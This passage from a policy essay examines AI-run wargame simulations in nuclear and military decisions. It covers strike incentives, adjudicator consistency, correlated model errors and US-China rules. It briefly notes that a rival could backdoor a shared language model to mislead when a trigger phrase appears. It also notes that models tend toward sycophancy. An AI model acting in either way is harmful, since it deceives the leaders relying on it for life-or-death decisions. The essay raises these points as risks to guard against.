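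*Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk, 2006) describes how Russian commentators rejected the calculation and speculated about the motives for publishing it. Sergey Karaganov, a prominent strategist, suggested that the article was meant to provoke Russia into wasting money on weapons. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, called it a provocation and worried that it would weaken pro-Western politicians in Russia. If an article by university researchers could look like a message from the American government, a leaked military simulation would look much more like one.

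Fear of a disarming strike may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. According to Lieber and Press, Soviet accounts suggest that Moscow sent missiles to Cuba partly to escape American nuclear superiority. That superiority was real, but a government that wrongly believed itself vulnerable would have the same motive.

The danger grows in a crisis because a strike can look worthwhile even when it is unlikely to destroy every enemy missile. Suppose A and B have 100 missiles each, and A's simulation puts its chance of destroying each of B's at 97 per cent. A then expects three missiles to land on its territory if it strikes first, and 100 if it waits and B attacks. Counting only those missiles, A does better to strike first if it thinks the chance that B will attack is above 3 per cent. Strategists call this motive damage limitation. If A could really destroy only 70 per cent of B's missiles,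 30 would land, and A would do better to strike first only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 30 per cent. An optimistic simulation therefore makes A willing to start a nuclear war on much weaker evidence that B will attack.

B can do the same calculation. Even if B knows the simulation is wrong, it has to worry that A might believe it. B could try to prove that its missiles would survive, but the proof might reveal where they are. B could also build more missiles or keep more submarines at sea, which would make it safer without requiring faster decisions. Or it could prepare to launch on warning of an attack, which is cheaper and quicker but means a false alarm could start the war.

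Horowitz expects the countries most tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces to be those that doubt their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, says small nuclear states may also have a reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before an attack disarms them. For such a state, a rumour that a rival's AI can find all its launchers could be nearly as alarming as the real ability.

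Wirtz thought a threatened country could protect itself with modest steps, such as moving a few mobile missiles out of their garrisons. That is probably right if the rival recognises the move as defensive. But a warning program like the Soviet VRYAN would look for missiles leaving their garrisons as one sign of a coming attack. If A has decided from its simulation that it should strike at a 3 per cent risk, B's attempt to protect its missiles could set off the attack.

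## How could AI simulation improve a leader's judgment?

A leader who ignores AI simulations still has to judge a possible war, usually from a few wargames, a staff estimate and some historical comparisons. In his RUSI article, Leo Keay argues that refusing to use AI would also be risky, because leaders would rely on less evidence where mistakes are catastrophic. He thinks the worst failures in strategy come less from irrationality than from overconfidence in simple models of how a war will go. If the British officers of 1905 had played hundreds of different German invasions instead of one, they would have found it harder to mistake any one of them for a forecast.

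### Mapping the ways a war could go

If a dangerous event, such as an ally making a separate peace, happens in 2 per cent of the plausible ways a war could unfold, twenty games would miss it about two times in three, while 1,000 runs would almost certainly include it. Mistakes common to all the runs matter less here than when estimating the odds, because the leader only needs to learn that the event could happen and prepare for it.

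This use requires runs that differ in substance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that on creative tasks, language models' answers resemble one another much more than people's answers do. A thousand runs might therefore follow the same few paths. Designers can counter this by changing the leaders' goals, the allies' choices and the model between runs, and by counting distinct paths instead of runs. Experts then have to judge which paths are feasible. The briefing should describe those paths without suggesting that a path's share of the runs is its probability.

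### Finding the assumption that a victory depends on

AI also lets analysts test a predicted victory against far more changes in its assumptions than they could try by hand. If a prediction rests on 20 assumptions that could each be true or false, there are 20 single changes to test, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. A human staff might manage the single changes, but those tests would miss failures that occur only when two assumptions are wrong together. For example, a plan could survive losing its bases because tankers refuel the aircraft, and survive losing its tankers because the bases are close, yet fail if it loses both. Software could test every pair 100 times in 19,000 runs.

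Analysts can only change assumptions they can find. In a computer combat model, most assumptions are numbers in a file. When a language model decides the outcomes, many of its assumptions about morale or surrender come from its training, and nobody can look them up. Letting one system both write and test a plan is also dangerous. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that generates operational plans, tests them in a demanding simulation and scores them. If planners keep revising a plan until it scores well, they may end up with one that exploits the simulation's errors.

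Suppose a president is deciding whether to fight for a distant island worth 100. The war would cost the country 15, and the other side has offered a settlement worth 40. A briefing gives a 70 per cent chance of victory, based on 1,000 simulation runs, with a margin of error of three percentage points. On average, fighting would be worth 55 (70 per cent of 100, minus 15), more than the settlement.

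All 1,000 runs assumed that an ally would open its air bases on the first day. When analysts close the bases and change nothing else, the chance of victory falls to 30 per cent. That drop is more than ten times the margin of error, which covers only random variation between runs, not the effect of changing an assumption.

| The ally's bases | Chance of victory | Average value of the war | Compared with the settlement |
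| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 70% | 55 | 15 better |
| Equally likely to be open or closed | 50% | 35 | 5 worse |
| Closed | 30% | 15 | 25 worse |

War is better than the settlement only if the chance of victory is above 55 per cent, which requires a more than 62.5 per cent chance that the ally will open its bases.

The first sentence of the briefing should report victory in 70 per cent of runs if the ally opens its bases and in 30 per cent if it does not. A single average of 50 per cent would hide the effect of the ally's decision, which is the one thing the president could find out. The briefing should then give the staff's estimate of how likely the ally is to open its bases, name who made the estimate, and compare it with the 62.5 per cent that the case for war requires. It should also advise the president to ask the ally before deciding. The answer might be more useful than another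 million runs, although an ally can promise its bases and change its mind once they come under missile attack.

Finally, the briefing should state what the numbers don't include. If one run in 20 also ended in a nuclear exchange that caused a further loss of 1,000, the settlement would be better even with the bases open.

### Challenging the staff and supporting human games

Officers who have worked on a plan for months have reasons to defend it, and their juniors may be reluctant to criticize it. An AI player has no career at stake and can argue the enemy's side repeatedly. Panda and Reddie object to replacing human players with AI, but they think it could help people work through an adversary's likely responses as an assistant.

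Language models tend to be sycophantic, so someone outside the planning staff should write the instructions and tell the model to defeat the plan instead of assessing it. The staff could then answer each objection in writing, so the leader can see which ones they failed to answer. People tend to regard a chatbot that challenges them as biased, so an objection the leader can check, such as a fuel shortage on day nine, will probably be more persuasive than a speech in the voice of an enemy general. The objection is useful even if the real enemy would never have thought of it.

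Panda and Reddie think AI is most immediately useful for writing scenarios. A model can draft events that put pressure on players, prepare answers to their likely questions, and check the scenario for contradictions before anyone plays it. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) comes from US Army-sponsored work of this kind. After the game, a model can search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' stated reasons did not match their decisions.

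People have to check this work too. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, describe a system for analysing the records of military simulations at a Chinese state electronics company. They found that a single instruction did not produce a good report, so they had the model work in several rounds, check itself and use separate tools for calculations. A self-check can catch a wrong sum, but the model may repeat its misunderstanding of why a commander retreated, so someone who watched the game should compare a sample of the findings with the record.

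### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**Stating goals and prompts.** League and Dawson saw nuclear use begin when they gave one side an explicit goal, so readers need to know the players' instructions to interpret such a result. The instructions alone are not enough, because models interpret the same words differently. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested AI adjudicators on 378 player actions from nine scripted games about an AI security incident. For each action, the adjudicator set the difficulty, which was the number a die roll had to reach for the action to succeed. Two models were told to start from the rulebook's difficulty and adjust it where the player's argument justified a change. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the rulebook's number in 93 per cent of its rulings, and Claude Opus 5 kept it in 16 per cent. A briefing should therefore give the model and its version along with the instructions.

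Epstein also had each model judge the same actions again with the same die rolls. The table shows how often an action's outcome changed from success to failure or the reverse.

| Who sets the difficulty | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rulebook, with adjustments by the AI | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| The AI alone | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Written rules made the rulings much more consistent, though Epstein did not measure which rulings were right.

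**Reporting the full range of outcomes.** A panel of four AI adjudicators reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out. A reviewer who compared only the success rates would have seen little difference. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, so Epstein recommends stating how many rulings support each conclusion. Averages can also hide differences between opponents. In one scenario of *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning, an AI player averaged 50 per cent by winning every game against one standard opponent and none against the other.

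**Using several unrelated models** is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checking model from a different family was no more independent than one from the same family.

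A majority vote among AI models can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If war simulations are similar, a leader could learn more from reading the dissenting result than from the majority result.

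Choosing models that measurably differ in how they produce text makes their majority vote slightly more accurate. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of five such models, and the groups' majority votes were wrong about 10% less often than those of equally capable groups. All the tests had an answer key, so they don't measure how much models' errors overlap when they predict what a foreign leader would do.

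Lamparth and colleagues showed that researchers can compare AI players with human experts, and found that newer models matched the experts less well than an older one. A comparison made with last year's model is therefore weak evidence about this year's, and League and Dawson want a continuing programme of experiments to calibrate AI players. Comparison with humans is probably the most informative safeguard and also the most expensive, because it requires human games, and avoiding their cost is a large part of the reason for using AI. A government could limit the expense by comparing people and models on a few scenarios that resemble the decision it faces.

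Epstein proposes, but did not test, having adjudicators record a reason for each ruling and having someone who did not write the scoring rules audit the record. The reviewer should be a person, since Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because judges and models share some of the same mistakes. Reviewers also need protection from the officials they displease. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, for example, was abolished soon after it angered McNamara.

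A simulation's sponsor should choose the question, but somebody else should write the scoring rules before the first run. The evidence for separating these roles is mostly historical, and Millennium Challenge is the best-known example. Epstein's results also show that an adjudicator can change who wins without visibly changing the overall success rate, so a sponsor's influence could be hard to detect afterwards. The rules should also count what the winner loses, which the scoring in Payne's tournament did not.

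### Could rivals share a simulation?

If two leaders believed the same simulation, they could not both expect to win. But Singer doesn't expect any country to reveal what its military AI can do. He writes that China has recently used wargames to practise "break[ing] intelligence" in battles where each side uses AI to try to distort what the other perceives.

A government invited to use a rival's simulation would have good reason to distrust it. The rival could enter false data about its own forces. It could also log the government's questions, and repeated questions about one strait would reveal where the government may attack. If the simulation used a language model, the rival could have trained it to give a misleading answer whenever a certain phrase appeared. Handing over the whole model would not remove this suspicion, because nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule out every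 such trick.

The two sides might also want the simulation to reach different conclusions. For example, a country that fears an attack wants its rival to expect terrible losses, while one that threatens to use nuclear weapons to protect its allies may want limited nuclear war to look manageable, because that makes its threat more believable. So each side would suspect the other's assumptions even if both were honest.

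Rivals could more easily share a model of effects that depend little on military secrets, such as how fires spread, how soot cools the climate and how many people starve. Scientists from both countries could write and publish the program together, and each government could run it on its own computers with its own secret data. The governments might still disagree about who would win, but they would calculate the harm in the same way, and in a nuclear war the harm matters more than who wins. Nuclear winter research set a precedent in the 1980s, when Soviet and American models gave similar results and Gorbachev took them seriously.

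In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China and the United States could use it to discuss a joint model of nuclear war, though that would be a large addition to its agenda.

### What current rules cover

American law and the understandings with China deal with who orders a launch or a major attack. A Pentagon rule on validating models covers some simulations. None of them limits what AI advice a president may hear before deciding.

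U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence act for fiscal 2025, states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This protects the step after the decision, so a president could still make the decision because of a faulty simulation, and officers could carry it out by hand in full compliance. The section is a statement of policy with no penalties, and it also supports using AI to make planning more efficient.

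The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons leaves the same gap, because it would still allow a leader to consult AI as an adviser. A reader who commented on Singer's essay thought a leader with access to the best adviser in history would probably consult it, even if only as one adviser among many.

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi discussed a principle that extends beyond nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A leader who orders an invasion after reading an AI's forecast would still meet this condition. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)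 reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

Congress may tighten the rule on launches. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Its draft would also require realistic testing of autonomous weapons and military AI. A Pentagon office would supervise the testing, and the department wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the act, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

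The US Department of Defense's (DoD) Instruction 5000.61 (2024) requires DoD staff to check the models and simulations that support its decisions, and to certify each one for a specific use. They must record the version, assumptions and limitations. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces and capabilities accurately. The instruction does not mention AI or wargames, but it probably covers AI-run simulations, because DoD defines a model as any "physical, mathematical, or otherwise logical representation".

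The instruction would be difficult to apply to a simulated nuclear crisis because DoD has no real nuclear war to validate the simulation against. It is also unclear whether "forces and capabilities" include a foreign leader's willingness to retaliate. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new AI models could force its staff to repeat the checks several times a year.

The Defense Department describes methods for measuring uncertainty but does not require them, and the instruction has no rules about what a briefing must contain. In the example of the island, the staff could record the assumption about the ally's bases in the simulation's file, as the instruction requires, and still tell the president only that the chance of victory was 70 per cent. A White House aide who asked a chatbot the same question would not have to record the assumption, because the instruction applies only to the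 Defense Department.
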